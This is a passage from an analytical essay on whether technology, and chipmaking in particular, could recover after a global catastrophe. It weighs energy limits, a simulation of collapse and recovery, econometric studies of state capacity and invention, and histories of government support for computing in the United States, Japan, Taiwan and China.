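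Her guess for knowledge, though, seems low. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and roughly 700,000 of them are in countries that neither have nuclear weapons nor belong to a nuclear alliance. Around 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries. A chemistry textbook can't teach someone to run a chip factory, but it could save a society from repeating several hundred years of mistakes.

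Rodriguez puts the chance of eventual recovery at 97% to 99.99%. She gets this range by comparing the recovery time with the risk that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, wipes out humanity first, which she takes to be one in 870,000 a year. The calculation assumes that survivors always recover if they live long enough, so it can't be evidence against a permanent halt. When she published the draft, more than two years after writing it, she thought stagnation somewhat more likely than before, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

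### Scrap metal and missing coal

Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to rebuilding civilisation that Rodriguez summarises, describes how survivors could use the large amount of metal they would inherit. Toolmakers originally spent two or three centuries refining the precision screw, which lathes need to cut metal accurately, but survivors could salvage one and use it to make many more. In the 1980s a machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

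Prisoners in the Second World War improvised a crude semiconductor device for radio receivers. A pencil lead touching a rusty razor blade let current through in only one direction, as the receiver required. This device is far simpler than a processor. But people who could wind wire and make simple switches could build something like Zuse's relay computer of 1941, so a society with electricity could probably regain the earliest kind of computing fairly quickly.

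Energy is a more serious problem, because industrial countries have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. A reader of Jehn's post argues that industry depended on cheap fossil fuel from the start and may be impossible to rebuild without it. Dartnell also writes that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at best.

The philosopher Toby Ord takes the opposite view in *The Precipice* (2020). He thinks coal would be easier to get than it was in the eighteenth century, because survivors could use mines that are already open, and that reforging old railings is much easier than smelting iron from ore. Rodriguez supports his point about coal with the example of a single surface mine in the United States that produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. However, such mines use enormous machines to strip away the rock above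 the coal, and people with picks and shovels would extract far less.

Charcoal could replace some of the coal. It burns hotter and comes from a renewable source, but it needs a lot of land. Economic historians often use a rough figure of one acre of managed woodland to produce as much heat each year as a ton of coal. At that rate, replacing Britain's coal in 1850 would have taken 50 million acres, nearly nine-tenths of the land in Great Britain. A much smaller population would have more woodland per person but fewer people to cut it.

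Chip factories mostly need electricity, which survivors could get from wind and water. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it. That would run a workshop, but a chip factory that draws 60 megawatts would need over 10,000 such windmills and some way to keep the supply steady. Hydroelectric dams are much better suited to this, and many would survive a war. Oil for transport would be harder to replace, because growing enough crops or wood to fuel even one car takes a lot of land.

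The lack of easy fuel seems more likely to slow a recovery than to prevent it. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), expects humanity to recover from most collapses but worries enough about coal to recommend leaving some of the accessible deposits in the ground. The worry grows if civilisation collapses repeatedly. Rodriguez thinks there are probably enough resources for one recovery or a few, but is much less confident about many. Dartnell and Haydn Belfield, a catastrophic-risk researcher who has written on recovery from collapse, both advised Rodriguez, so her relative optimism isn't entirely independent of their work.

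### Would research return as well as machines?

A society could regain electricity, steel and simple computers and still make little further progress. Fast growth, which greatly affects the total time lost, needs professional researchers. Growing food need not occupy everyone. Rodriguez notes that one farm worker using the methods of the British agricultural revolution can feed five other people. Whether some of those five become researchers depends on schools, funding, and rules that let inventors profit from their work.

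Historians who think growing markets were enough to start the industrial revolution have reason to expect research to return by itself after a collapse. Those who think it also required unusual institutions and a culture that valued invention have more reason to worry that it won't. Rodriguez points out that institutions often outlast technologies. Many modern political and religious traditions are far older than any machine still in use. But a tradition can survive without supporting research, as parliaments and churches did for centuries before anyone set up an industrial laboratory.

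MacAskill has argued more recently that a culture formed by a global catastrophe would probably be less cooperative, less trusting and less open-minded. This is plausible for people who have lived through years of hunger and violence, but less so for countries that are not bombed and can still feed themselves. Australia and New Zealand, for example, have good universities and courts and lie far from the most likely targets. Neither makes leading-edge chips, but they could keep training scientists while industry elsewhere recovered.

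Research communities recover slowly even in good conditions, as German universities did after the dismissals of the 1930s. Most countries today have access to the same textbooks, but only a few have built a large chip industry. This suggests that textbooks and peace aren't enough to produce one, but it is weak evidence about what the other countries could do if they had to, because many of them could buy chips and never needed to make them.

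### A simulation of ten futures

No global collapse has occurred in recorded history, so some researchers have used simulations instead. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) modelled ten possible futures over 1,000 years, partly to estimate how often a distant civilisation would be active enough for astronomers to detect. In their simulations, civilisation was active between 38% and 100% of the time.

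In Blanco and colleagues' model, technology improves and resources run down by fixed amounts each year. Civilisation collapses when resources run out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology and stays inactive for a set number of years before it regains a set share of its original resources and starts again. Blanco and colleagues ran each of the ten futures 200 times with small random variations. They chose most of the settings to fit written descriptions of the futures, and state that the values for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation".

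Simple arithmetic reproduces the lowest result. In a future called Living with the Land, civilisation starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years. It is then inactive for 100 years and gets back 60 units, enough for another 24 years. Six of these revivals fit into 1,000 years, giving a total of 384 active years, or 38%. Over a much longer period the share would fall towards 19%, so even this figure depends on how long the simulation runs.

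The best results also follow directly from the settings. Two of the futures never collapse because Blanco and colleagues gave them no disasters and resources that never run down. The effects of government are assumptions too. The researchers set recovery at 40 to 60 years under a single ruler and 50 to 100 under a small group, so the simulation isn't evidence that one kind of government recovers faster.

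The simulation also cannot show whether civilisation would restart, because its rules require a restart after every collapse. But technology can still stop advancing permanently under the same rules. In Living with the Land, the technology index climbs from 1 to 2.44 before the first collapse, then drops to 0.49. It reaches only 0.63 in the first revival, and later peaks settle at about 0.18. The published measure does not capture this decline, because it counts a civilisation as active whenever it has any resources, however primitive its technology.

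That outcome depends on how fast people relearn what they have lost. The model assumes they progress no faster than the first time. To regain the old peak within a 24-year revival, they would have to progress about 14 times as fast, which is well within Rodriguez's range of 2.7 to 90. The simulation therefore can't settle the disagreement between optimists and pessimists, but it shows how much that disagreement depends on the speed of relearning.

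### When a permanent halt becomes plausible

A permanent halt would be very unlikely after a war that left several industrial regions with power, universities and some older fabs. These regions wouldn't need to repeat any of Jehn's three transitions. But they would lack many of the skills needed to make the best chips, and the histories of the bomb and Fogbank suggest that relearning such skills takes years, or perhaps decades when many are missing at once.

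The risk is higher if industry collapses everywhere and only farming societies with books remain, because regression could then last for centuries. It would be permanent only if something held back every region indefinitely, such as a lack of usable energy, a worldwide loss of cultural support for research, or a population that stayed small. If 50 million people each spent $100 a year on chips, annual sales would be $5 billion, and a single leading-edge fab would cost more than six years of sales. Such a society might keep making simple processors forever without being able to afford better ones.

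A permanent halt is most plausible if the survivors are small, scattered bands who have lost both farming and reading. Their descendants would have to go through all three transitions, and much of the libraries and scrap metal would have decayed by the time they could use them. Humans lived for roughly 200,000 years before they farmed, and began only when the climate became warm and stable. If a catastrophe or continued global warming ended that climate for long enough, people might survive indefinitely without ever building another computer.

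## Statistical studies of government capacity and invention

The largest boost in Rodriguez's estimate of recovery time comes from her guess about surviving institutions. Economists have tried to measure how much one such institution, a capable government, contributes to invention in ordinary times. Their estimates are better founded than her guess, but they come from places where the government was working reasonably well.

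### Measuring state capacity

Studies often measure state capacity by tax revenue as a share of national income. Taxes are hard to collect, so a government that raises a lot of money probably has competent officials, good records and control of most of its territory. But the measure can be too low for a capable government that chooses to stay small, as Singapore's does, and too high for an incapable one that lives off oil royalties.

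Researchers can also count the government offices or officials in each district. This works for periods before anyone measured national income, and it allows comparisons between neighbouring counties. But a count doesn't show whether an office is working or its staff have stopped turning up.

Expert ratings measure competence more directly. The World Bank's index of government effectiveness, for example, combines surveys and expert assessments of public services and the civil service. But an expert who knows a country is rich and technologically advanced may assume its officials are competent. The index also starts in 1996, too late to record how far capacity fell when the Soviet Union broke up.

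Other studies look at one thing that capable governments do, such as fund research. Research budgets are easy to measure, but they are a small part of state capacity.

Even a perfect measure of government capacity wouldn't show that good government causes invention, because rich, inventive places can afford better government. A region full of successful companies has more income to tax, and it can spend the money on better judges and schools. Economists call this reverse causation. Something else, such as an old university or a good harbour, could also help both government and invention. Researchers try to get around these problems by checking which came first, or by finding changes in government activity that had nothing to do with how inventive a place was.

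### Post offices and patents

Postmasters made up 69% of the American federal government's civilian workforce in 1816 and 79% in 1841, so *State Capacity and American Technology* (Acemoglu, Moscona and Robinson, 2016) uses the number of post offices in a county to measure how far the state reached there. Post offices brought news of other people's inventions, and inventors could mail patent applications free of postage. Where there was a post office, other parts of the state, such as courts and land registration, were probably working nearby too.

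The study followed 935 counties at nine dates from 1837 to 1899. It compared each county with itself over time, after allowing for its population and for changes that affected the whole country. In simplified form, the model is

log(1 + patents) = β₁P₁ + β₂P₂ + β₃P₃ + β₄P₄ + controls

P₁ is the logarithm of one plus the number of post offices at the previous date in the data, P₂ is the same figure one date earlier, and so on. The dates are 3 to 12 years apart. Each β measures how strongly past numbers of post offices predict present patents.

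In the main estimates, the number of post offices in a county at the previous date in the data did not predict patenting, but the numbers from three or four dates back clearly did. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that a first post office in a county with no patents was eventually associated with 0.18 more patents. In an average county, which had about 20 post offices and six patents, one more post office was associated with 0.08 more patents.

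These effects shrink once the model allows for other differences between counties. Literate counties or those with a lot of manufacturing might have become more inventive anyway. When Acemoglu and colleagues let patenting trends vary with counties' literacy, slave population, farmland and manufacturing, the estimated effect of a first post office fell from 0.18 patents to 0.05.

If inventive counties attracted post offices, patents should have risen before the offices opened. Acemoglu and colleagues tested for this by adding post office counts for the current and next dates to their analysis, and neither count had a clear link with patents. That makes simple reverse causation unlikely. A railway could still have brought a post office first and inventors twenty years later, although the government often opened offices for reasons unrelated to local business. In Oklahoma it sometimes opened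 them before settlers had arrived. The researchers say they haven't proved cause and effect.

Free postage could have increased the number of patents without increasing the number of inventions. If so, patents should have risen soon after a post office opened, but the main estimates show a delay of about two decades. However, two alternative statistical models show a link at the previous date, so easier filing may explain part of the result.

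Evidence from Canada is less favourable. Geloso and Makovi (2020), in *State Capacity and the Post Office*, used farm data from 1831, 1851 and 1861 to compare places in Quebec that gained or lost a post office with places that didn't. Quebec was the poorest part of North America and seemed to have the most to gain, but they found no effect on farm output per acre. This is compatible with the American result, since farmers can raise output without inventing anything and patented inventions may have no use on a farm. But it suggests that a post office wasn't enough to make a poor region more productive.

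Together, the two studies are modest evidence that the reach of the state helped invention in nineteenth-century America, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Government quality in European regions

In *Quality of Government and Innovative Performance in the Regions of Europe*, Rodríguez-Pose and Di Cataldo (2015) compared regional patenting between 1997 and 2009 with scores for corruption, the rule of law and government effectiveness. They found that better-governed regions were more innovative. They also concluded that corrupt and ineffective government in poorer regions on the edge of the European Union undermined other efforts to promote innovation, such as research spending.

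This fits the Soviet experience, where computing fell further behind despite huge research budgets. But reverse causation is harder to rule out here than in the post office study, because people's opinion of their government probably improves when the local economy does well. The differences in government quality are also fairly small by world standards, since even a badly governed region of the European Union has police, schools and a stable currency.

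### Wartime research contracts

Before 1940 the United States government funded very little research outside agriculture. Then it created what became the Office of Scientific Research and Development, run by the engineer Vannevar Bush. The office signed 2,254 contracts worth more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars with 461 companies, universities and other organisations. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

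*America, Jump-Started* (2023) uses these contracts to test whether a burst of public research has lasting effects. Gross and Sampat divided American invention into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. They calculated the share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that the office had funded, then compared the clusters' patenting from 1930 to 1970.

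Heavily funded clusters had grown no faster than others before 1940. They surged during the war, fell back briefly when it ended, and then grew for decades. A cluster with twice the wartime share of another had about 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, relative to prewar levels. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters produced 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no funding.

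Middlesex County was an extreme case. It contains the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the office set up its main radar laboratory. Communications patents in the county rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then returned to their prewar level, and by 1965 had grown to more than ten times that level.

Officials at the office chose projects mainly for their use in the war, and they preferred contractors who could deliver quickly. For example, they gave the atomic bomb priority over advanced rockets because they expected rockets to matter mostly in later wars. These priorities, and the similar growth of the clusters before 1940, make it less likely that the office simply backed places and technologies that were about to take off anyway.

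During the later growth, existing local firms patented more, firms from other counties moved their research in, and new firms appeared. The wartime contractors and patents that cited their work were not the main source of the growth. Continued military funding doesn't explain the result, because the effect was similar in clusters that received a lot of government research money after the war and in those that received little.

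Some of this growth may have come from inventors or companies moving their research from other places, since patenting declined in some lightly funded clusters. To see whether the whole country gained, Gross and Sampat compared patents in the United States with patents in Britain and France. In the most heavily funded technologies, American patenting rose over 50% more than patenting in the other two countries, relative to technologies the office hadn't funded. General war damage in Europe can't explain this difference, because it would have affected unfunded technologies too, but a particular weakness in European electronics could.

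The contracts had no detectable effect in most of the country. All of the growth came from the 5% of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, and the effect was about twice as large in places with a leading university. The government could organise research quickly partly because laboratories, engineers and companies already existed.

Gross and Sampat doubt that the result would apply directly today, when research is larger and more international. They also warn in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* against treating the war as a template for other problems.

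### Did the war really help?

Alexander Field, an economic historian, thinks that the war slowed later American growth. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, measures total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × growth in hours worked − 0.3 × growth in capital

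In manufacturing between 1941 and 1948, output grew by 1.98% a year, hours by 1.94% and capital by 3.90%. Total factor productivity therefore fell by about 0.55% a year. Field starts in 1941 and ends in 1948 to avoid measuring the temporary effects of war production.

| Period | Yearly change in US manufacturing productivity |
|---|---|
| 1919–29 | +5.12% |
| 1929–41 | +3.25% |
| 1941–48 | −0.55% |
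| 1949–73 | +1.49% |

The economist Robert Gordon argued that people in factories learned to work more efficiently during the war and didn't forget how afterwards. Field replies that they mostly learned to make products that nobody needed in such numbers again. American factories built about 276,000 military aircraft between 1942 and 1945, but only 742 B-52 bombers in the years after the war. Ships, aircraft and other transport equipment apart from cars grew from 2.2% of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7% in 1944, then fell to 2.7% by 1948.

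Even the famous wartime successes had hidden drawbacks. Shipyards built 2,710 Liberty cargo ships with less and less labour per ship, partly by welding the hulls instead of riveting them. More than 100 of these ships sank within ten years because poor welds led to cracks. At Ford's Willow Run aircraft plant, managers eventually refused to accommodate more design changes, so thousands of new planes went straight to centres where workers replaced some of their equipment.

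Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) studied this learning in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* In peacetime, it is hard to tell whether higher output lowers costs or lower costs raise output by attracting buyers. World War II largely removes this ambiguity because the military bought what it needed regardless of price trends. Lafond and colleagues attribute the fall in costs about equally to production experience and to a trend that would have continued without it. Government orders can therefore make products cheaper, but an ordinary learning curve may overstate their effect by about a factor of two.

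Field makes a good case that mass-producing weapons did little for postwar factories, but a weaker case against all wartime research. Much of the productivity decline in his figures comes from the rapid growth of capital, which includes plants built for the war. If capital had grown by only 1.1% a year, as it did in the 1930s, and nothing else had changed, productivity would have risen by about 0.3% a year instead of falling, though that is still far below the prewar rate. Productivity growth had also been slowing since the 1920s, so some of the later slowdown might have happened without a war.

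Field's findings are compatible with Gross and Sampat's because they measure different things. Field's figures cover all manufacturing, including cars, food and steel. The lasting effect of the research contracts was concentrated in electrical and electronic technology, and most of it appeared after 1948. If, for example, electronics made up 2% of manufacturing output and its productivity grew by 10% a year, it would add only 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth in manufacturing as a whole, which a small decline elsewhere would offset.

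Field also argues that many wartime advances, including jet engines, might have arrived as quickly in peacetime. The same could be true of electronics. But the cost of computing began to fall quickly around 1944, while productivity in the rest of manufacturing was doing badly, which suggests computing benefited from something most factories didn't.

### Does public research replace private research?

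A government that pays for research may draw engineers away from companies. Training an engineer takes years, so in the short run extra public money might raise engineers' pay without increasing the amount of research. Economists call this crowding out. An extreme version occurred in wartime America, where the government stopped the production of passenger cars in February 1942. Design work on new models stopped for thirty months, and manufacturers couldn't make television sets until August 1945.

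In more ordinary conditions, however, the evidence suggests that government funding increases private research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) used data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on firms in France, and found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to an increase of about 5% in privately funded research. Productivity also rose, which suggests that companies weren't just paying the same engineers more.

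Because governments may give more money to industries that are already growing, Moretti and colleagues used changes in defence research spending that they could predict without knowing how well an industry was doing. Suppose the aircraft industry usually receives a fifth of a country's defence research money. If a new military threat raises the total by $1 billion, aircraft research would be expected to receive an extra $200 million. That increase has more to do with foreign policy than with the industry's prospects.

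A weakness of this method is that a military threat may also lead companies to do more research because they expect more weapons orders. But the American war contracts provide separate evidence. By the late 1960s, clusters with twice the wartime funding share had roughly 20% more patents without government funding and roughly 20% more with it. If public research had mainly displaced private research, we would expect private patents to have lagged behind government-funded ones.

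Crowding out seems most likely when a government takes a large share of the available engineers at once, as it does in a total war. After a nuclear war, even a highly capable government might put its surviving engineers to work on power grids and water supplies. That might well be the right choice, but chip research could stop for years.

### From small changes to a large fall

These studies measure how invention changes with an additional post office, a larger research budget or somewhat less corruption. None includes a government that lost most of its capacity, so using them to predict the effect of a collapse means extrapolating far beyond their data.

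The estimate from Moretti and colleagues shows how much depends on that assumption. If cuts have the opposite effect of increases, a 10% cut in government-funded research reduces private research by 5%. A 90% cut then reduces private research by 45% if the relationship is a straight line, but by 68% if private research varies with the square root of government funding. The two versions give almost the same answer for a 10% cut, so it is hard to tell from data on small changes which is right.

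In the simple model of chip research, a 45% loss of effort would at first slow growth in chip density from 35% a year to about 19%, and a 68% loss would slow it to about 11%. Neither version can be right in every case. The square-root version implies that private research would disappear without government funding, but American companies and foundations paid for plenty of research before 1940, when there was hardly any federal money for it.

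The post office estimates are just as hard to extend. Taken literally, they imply that an average county that lost 18 of its 20 post offices would eventually lose 14% to 43% of its patents, depending on the version of the model. But that county would still be in a country with a patent office, courts and a national market. In a state collapse, the patent office might close too. Recorded patents would then fall to zero even if people were still inventing things, so they would no longer be a useful measure of invention.

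A large fall in government capacity could do more harm than these estimates suggest, because the functions of government support one another. A chip company can probably cope with losing a research grant, but it would find it much harder to cope if it also lost its power supply and the courts that enforce its contracts in the same year. Studies that look at changes in one function while the others keep working can't measure this combined effect.

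Some evidence also suggests less harm. The Office of Scientific Research and Development closed after the war, but the clusters it funded kept growing for at least 25 years, including those that received little government research money afterwards. Invention can therefore outlast the public programme that started it, at least where universities and companies keep operating.

If a government recovered but those universities and companies were gone, restoring its research budget would probably help much less. The wartime contracts had lasting effects only in counties that were already among the most inventive in the country.

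## Case studies of governments that sped up or restrained computing

American wartime research contracts raised patenting in electronics for decades. But an average over many contracts doesn't show what officials had to do well, or what companies would have done without them. Histories of particular programmes give some idea of both.

### Computers for the American military

The US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory paid for ENIAC, whose first job in 1945 was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. For the next fifteen years, the most advanced American computers usually came from government laboratories or companies with government contracts. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the government provided about three-quarters of the field's funding. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s and still paid for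 about 35% in 1963.

By 1950 the US government was still investing only $15 million to $20 million a year in computing, at most 1% of what the Manhattan Project had cost. The government also needed officials who understood computers. The National Bureau of Standards chose suppliers for other agencies, and it built its own computer when the first Univacs ran late.

Having several sponsors also helped. In 1944 the Navy began a flight simulator project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its leader, Jay Forrester, turned it into Whirlwind, a general-purpose computer fast enough to respond to events as they happened. He had budgeted $875,000 for the whole programme, but by 1947 he expected the computer alone to cost almost $3 million. The Navy's research office planned to cut the yearly budget from $1.15 million to $250,000. The Air Force rescued the project because it wanted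 the computer for SAGE, a system for detecting Soviet bombers. By 1953 Forrester's team had replaced Whirlwind's unreliable storage tubes with magnetic-core memory, which remained the industry's main memory until 1973. Soviet designers depended on central grants and had no second sponsor.

SAGE cost $8 billion to $12 billion and was out of date when the Air Force finished it in 1963, because missiles had become a greater threat than bombers. The project did much more for the computer industry. IBM built 56 computers for it and earned over $500 million. The non-profit company that wrote the software had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963, and 6,000 of them had left for other employers. A private firm would have had little reason to train so many people for its competitors.

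Electronic computers would probably have arrived without the American military, since engineers in Germany and Britain were also building them in the 1940s. But few private customers would have paid for a project as risky as Whirlwind, and the National Research Council dates a self-sustaining commercial industry to the early 1960s. Military money therefore probably sped up computing by an unknown number of years.

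AT&T did most of the research in telecommunications for civilian purposes, so military sponsorship isn't the only way to pay for long-term work. But AT&T was a regulated monopoly that could pass research costs on to its customers, which ordinary computer companies couldn't do.

Government money remained important to university computing research after the industry had matured. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) says that the federal government provided the vast majority of universities' funds for this research. Between 1976 and 1995, according to the National Academies, the Defense Department supplied about 60% of federal research funding in computer science and over 75% in electrical engineering.

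### The first customers for integrated circuits

The US government played a much larger role in buying chips than in inventing them. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, invented the transistor in 1947 for telephone equipment. It told the military only a week before the public announcement because it feared that officials would classify the device. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first integrated circuit in 1958 without government funding, though he knew that the armed services wanted smaller electronics.

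The services were meanwhile paying for other ways to shrink electronics. The Army spent $26 million on one called the Micromodule, while the Navy worked on thin-film circuits and the Air Force on "molecular electronics". Slomovic (1988) points out in *Anteing Up* that the integrated circuit didn't fit into any of these programmes.

But once the chip existed, officials took a risk on it. In 1962 NASA chose integrated circuits for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. IBM, then the largest private buyer of semiconductors, had decided not to use them in its System/360 computers. According to the Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers*, each Apollo computer used about 4,000 circuits, and the programme consumed 200,000 at $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in total.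 The whole American industry shipped only $4 million worth in 1962.

The table uses Slomovic's figures. The government shares for 1962 to 1964 are estimates by the economist John Tilton.

| Year | US shipments of integrated circuits | Federal government's share | Sales to other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | None |
| 1963 | $16 million | 94% | $1 million |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% | $6 million |
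| 1965 | $79 million | 72% | $22 million |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% | $70 million |
| 1967 | $228 million | 43% | $130 million |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% | $197 million |

Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, give a lower figure of about half for the share of American integrated circuits that went to military and space programmes in the early 1960s. That figure fits the market for all semiconductors, where the government's share was 48% in 1960, better than the market for integrated circuits alone.

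Early government orders mattered because chipmakers learned from production. Irwin and Klenow (1994), whom Bown and Wang cite, found that the unit cost of memory chips fell 20% each time cumulative output doubled. By the end of 1964, companies had sold $61 million worth of integrated circuits, only $7 million to private buyers. If these early chips followed the same learning rate, and private buyers had bought the same number without the government, chips would have cost about twice as much. The military probably paid more per chip than other customers, so its share of sales overstates its share of production and learning. But private buyers would also have bought fewer chips at double the price, which would have reduced learning further.

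Slomovic considers the argument that the industry would have appeared anyway, perhaps a few years later. Telephone exchanges needed electronic switches, and computers were becoming so large that failures among their thousands of separate parts would have forced manufacturers to combine them. She doesn't settle the question, because new chips led to new uses, which raised demand for chips. A delay of a few years seems about right, because private purchases rose ninefold between 1965 and 1968, so there were plenty of potential customers once chips became cheaper and proved reliable.

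The government's purchases depended on fairly ordinary administrative skills. Officials specified what they needed, told suppliers what went wrong, and paid them as work progressed. They also required second sources (other companies able to make the same part), which spread knowledge through the industry. A government with the same budget that couldn't test a chip or pay on time would have been a much less useful customer.

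### Japan's joint laboratory

In 1976 the Japanese government brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba to develop very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the technology for putting far more components on a chip. Politicians in the ruling party feared a new IBM computer and wanted the companies to share a laboratory, but the companies wanted money with no conditions attached. According to *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983), the companies accepted the plan only to get the funding, then argued for about half a year over where to put the laboratory.

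The project spent about 70 billion yen, or $288 million, over four years. Sakakibara says the government provided 30 billion yen of this as interest-free loans, while the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* describes 29 billion yen in subsidies. If the market interest rate is 7%, an interest-free loan repaid after ten years is worth about half as much to a company as a grant of the same size.

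About 100 researchers, most of them on loan from the five rivals, worked in the shared laboratory. Its manager, Yasuo Tarui, came from a government laboratory and chose the researchers by name. The project produced more than 1,000 patent applications and improved Japan's ability to make its own chipmaking equipment. The foreign share of the Japanese market for these machines fell from 70–80% early in the project to about 50% in 1980.

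All five companies were among the world's ten largest chip firms by 1990, up from three in 1980, according to the rankings in Bown and Wang. The project may not explain all of that rise, because Japanese companies had other advantages. Banks linked to them kept lending during slumps, so the companies could expand while American firms were cutting back. Japan also had high savings, and a strong dollar made its exports cheaper in the United States.

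Some of the project's bets were poor. It developed electron beams to replace light in printing chips, but factories still use light for mass production. The Japanese were also racing to match IBM's "Future System", which IBM had already abandoned. Still, the project spent two or three times as much each year as the five companies might otherwise have spent on semiconductor research. It probably helped them catch up sooner, but they already made chips and would have stayed in the business without it. None of them was among the top ten chipmakers by 2020.

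In 1986 the United States signed a trade agreement with Japan that limited Japanese chip exports. This raised chip prices, which hurt American computer makers and helped new competitors in South Korea and Taiwan enter the market. From 1988 the Defense Department gave $100 million a year for five years to SEMATECH, a research partnership of 14 American companies. Irwin and Klenow estimated in 1996 that SEMATECH's members reduced their own research spending. That may mean they stopped duplicating one another's work, but it also suggests that the public money didn't pay for much extra research.

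### How Taiwan got TSMC

Taiwan started with much less industry than Japan. Its government founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973. ITRI licensed an older chip process from the American company RCA, sent engineers to the United States to learn it, and built a pilot factory. In 1985 the government recruited Morris Chang, a former senior manager at Texas Instruments, to run ITRI, and soon asked him to create a chip company.

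Chang proposed a foundry that would not design its own chips. Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest. According to Bown and Wang, Taiwan's government provided $100 million, and TSMC opened in 1987. The Dutch company Philips bought more than a quarter of the shares and supplied technology. Officials pressed wealthy Taiwanese families to buy most of the rest.

The $100 million was the easy part, at less than a six-hundredth of the planned cost of TSMC's Arizona fabs. It would have achieved little if the state hadn't spent more than a decade training engineers in a competent institute, or if officials had interfered with Chang's choice of customers. Few poor countries have managed to do all of this.

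Without the government, Taiwan would almost certainly not have had TSMC. The world might still have had foundries, because some companies were already designing chips for other firms to make. Xilinx, an American company founded in 1984, had Seiko make its first chips in Japan. The Taiwanese programme therefore probably affected where chips were made more than how fast computing progressed. But location matters a great deal in a war, and much of the world's most advanced chip production is now in Taiwan.

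Foreign technology mattered as much as public money. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) found no country outside the United States that had developed a chip industry without a lot of foreign technology. This is a reason to doubt that a well-governed region could rebuild the industry alone after a catastrophe. Such a region might have old machines and manuals, but it would have no foreign company like RCA to train its engineers.

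### China's chip funds

China created a national chip investment fund in 2014 and has since added two more rounds. The third, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Local governments have spent heavily too. By 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was making 7-nanometre processors for Huawei's phones without EUV machines, but TSMC had started production at that level five years earlier.

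Some of the money was wasted, which shows that a government can be very good at raising money but poor at judging which applicants can build a fab. In Wuhan, a company called HSMC promised a fab costing well over $10 billion and attracted local government support, but it collapsed before making any chips. In 2022 the authorities opened corruption investigations into several people who had managed the national fund.

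Goldberg and colleagues conclude that China's subsidies are comparable to those of other countries once they adjust for the size of its market, but two limitations weaken this conclusion. The policy database they use leaves out most of the Chinese government's financial support, because so much of it comes from local governments. They also estimate subsidies indirectly, by looking for production costs that are lower than the other factors in their model can explain, so they could mistake the effect of a factor missing from the model for a subsidy.

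Limited access to foreign technology is a more convincing explanation of why China has struggled to make leading-edge chips. China used policies similar to those of Taiwan and South Korea, but they were American allies and had better access to that technology. Without the state funds, China would probably still make many older chips, because its electronics factories need them, but it would have fewer fabs and import more. In 2018, Japan's trade ministry, METI, compared China's programme with the VLSI project and feared that Chinese support could create too much capacity.

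### The CHIPS Act

In August 2022, the United States passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $39 billion for factories, about $11 billion for research, and a tax credit for investment. TSMC had begun building in Arizona in 2021, so the act didn't cause its decision to build there, though the company probably expected some support. The act may have had more influence on TSMC's later plan for three fabs.

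The government changed the terms in August 2025, when it agreed to take 9.9% of Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *Guvernul SUA va deveni acționar în patru companii private*. Earlier CHIPS awards had promised Intel most of this money. The government also gave up its right to share in the profits from earlier payments or to reclaim them, and so lost some of its power to make Intel build what the company had promised.

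Officials were still revising the CHIPS programme in October 2026. The Commerce Department redirected up to $955 million of GlobalFoundries' existing award to chips that carry data as light, advanced packaging, and a specialised type of silicon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Shifts $955M in GlobalFoundries CHIPS Award*. Japan will finance two more GlobalFoundries plants in New York State under a trade agreement, and the first should open in 2029. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped trying to make the most advanced chips, so these plants will add capacity only for less advanced ones.

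On 22 October, the department announced plans to give four companies up to $389 million for research in return for non-voting shares, according to CNA's *US to award $389 million in R&D funds for power semiconductors*. Two-thirds of the money would go to companies developing fusion power. A further $56 million would help Sibelco develop ways to purify quartz, which chipmakers use in equipment for growing silicon crystals. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Plans $389M CHIPS R&D Awards for Power Chips* describes the agreements as letters of intent, so the companies may not receive the full amounts.

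Without the act, the United States would probably have fewer new fabs, but the world's total capacity might be about the same because companies would have built some of them in Asia instead. The programme's main benefit in a catastrophe would be that fabs in America could survive a war over Taiwan, though they would still need foreign machines and materials.

### Was the state an entrepreneur?

*The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), by the economist Mariana Mazzucato, makes the best-known argument for government as an investor in technology. She argues that governments create new markets by taking early risks that private investors avoid, as well as correcting small failures in private markets. Her favourite example is the iPhone, which depends on the internet, satellite navigation and other technologies that began with public money. She thinks the public should share in the profits, for instance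 through shares in the companies that governments support.

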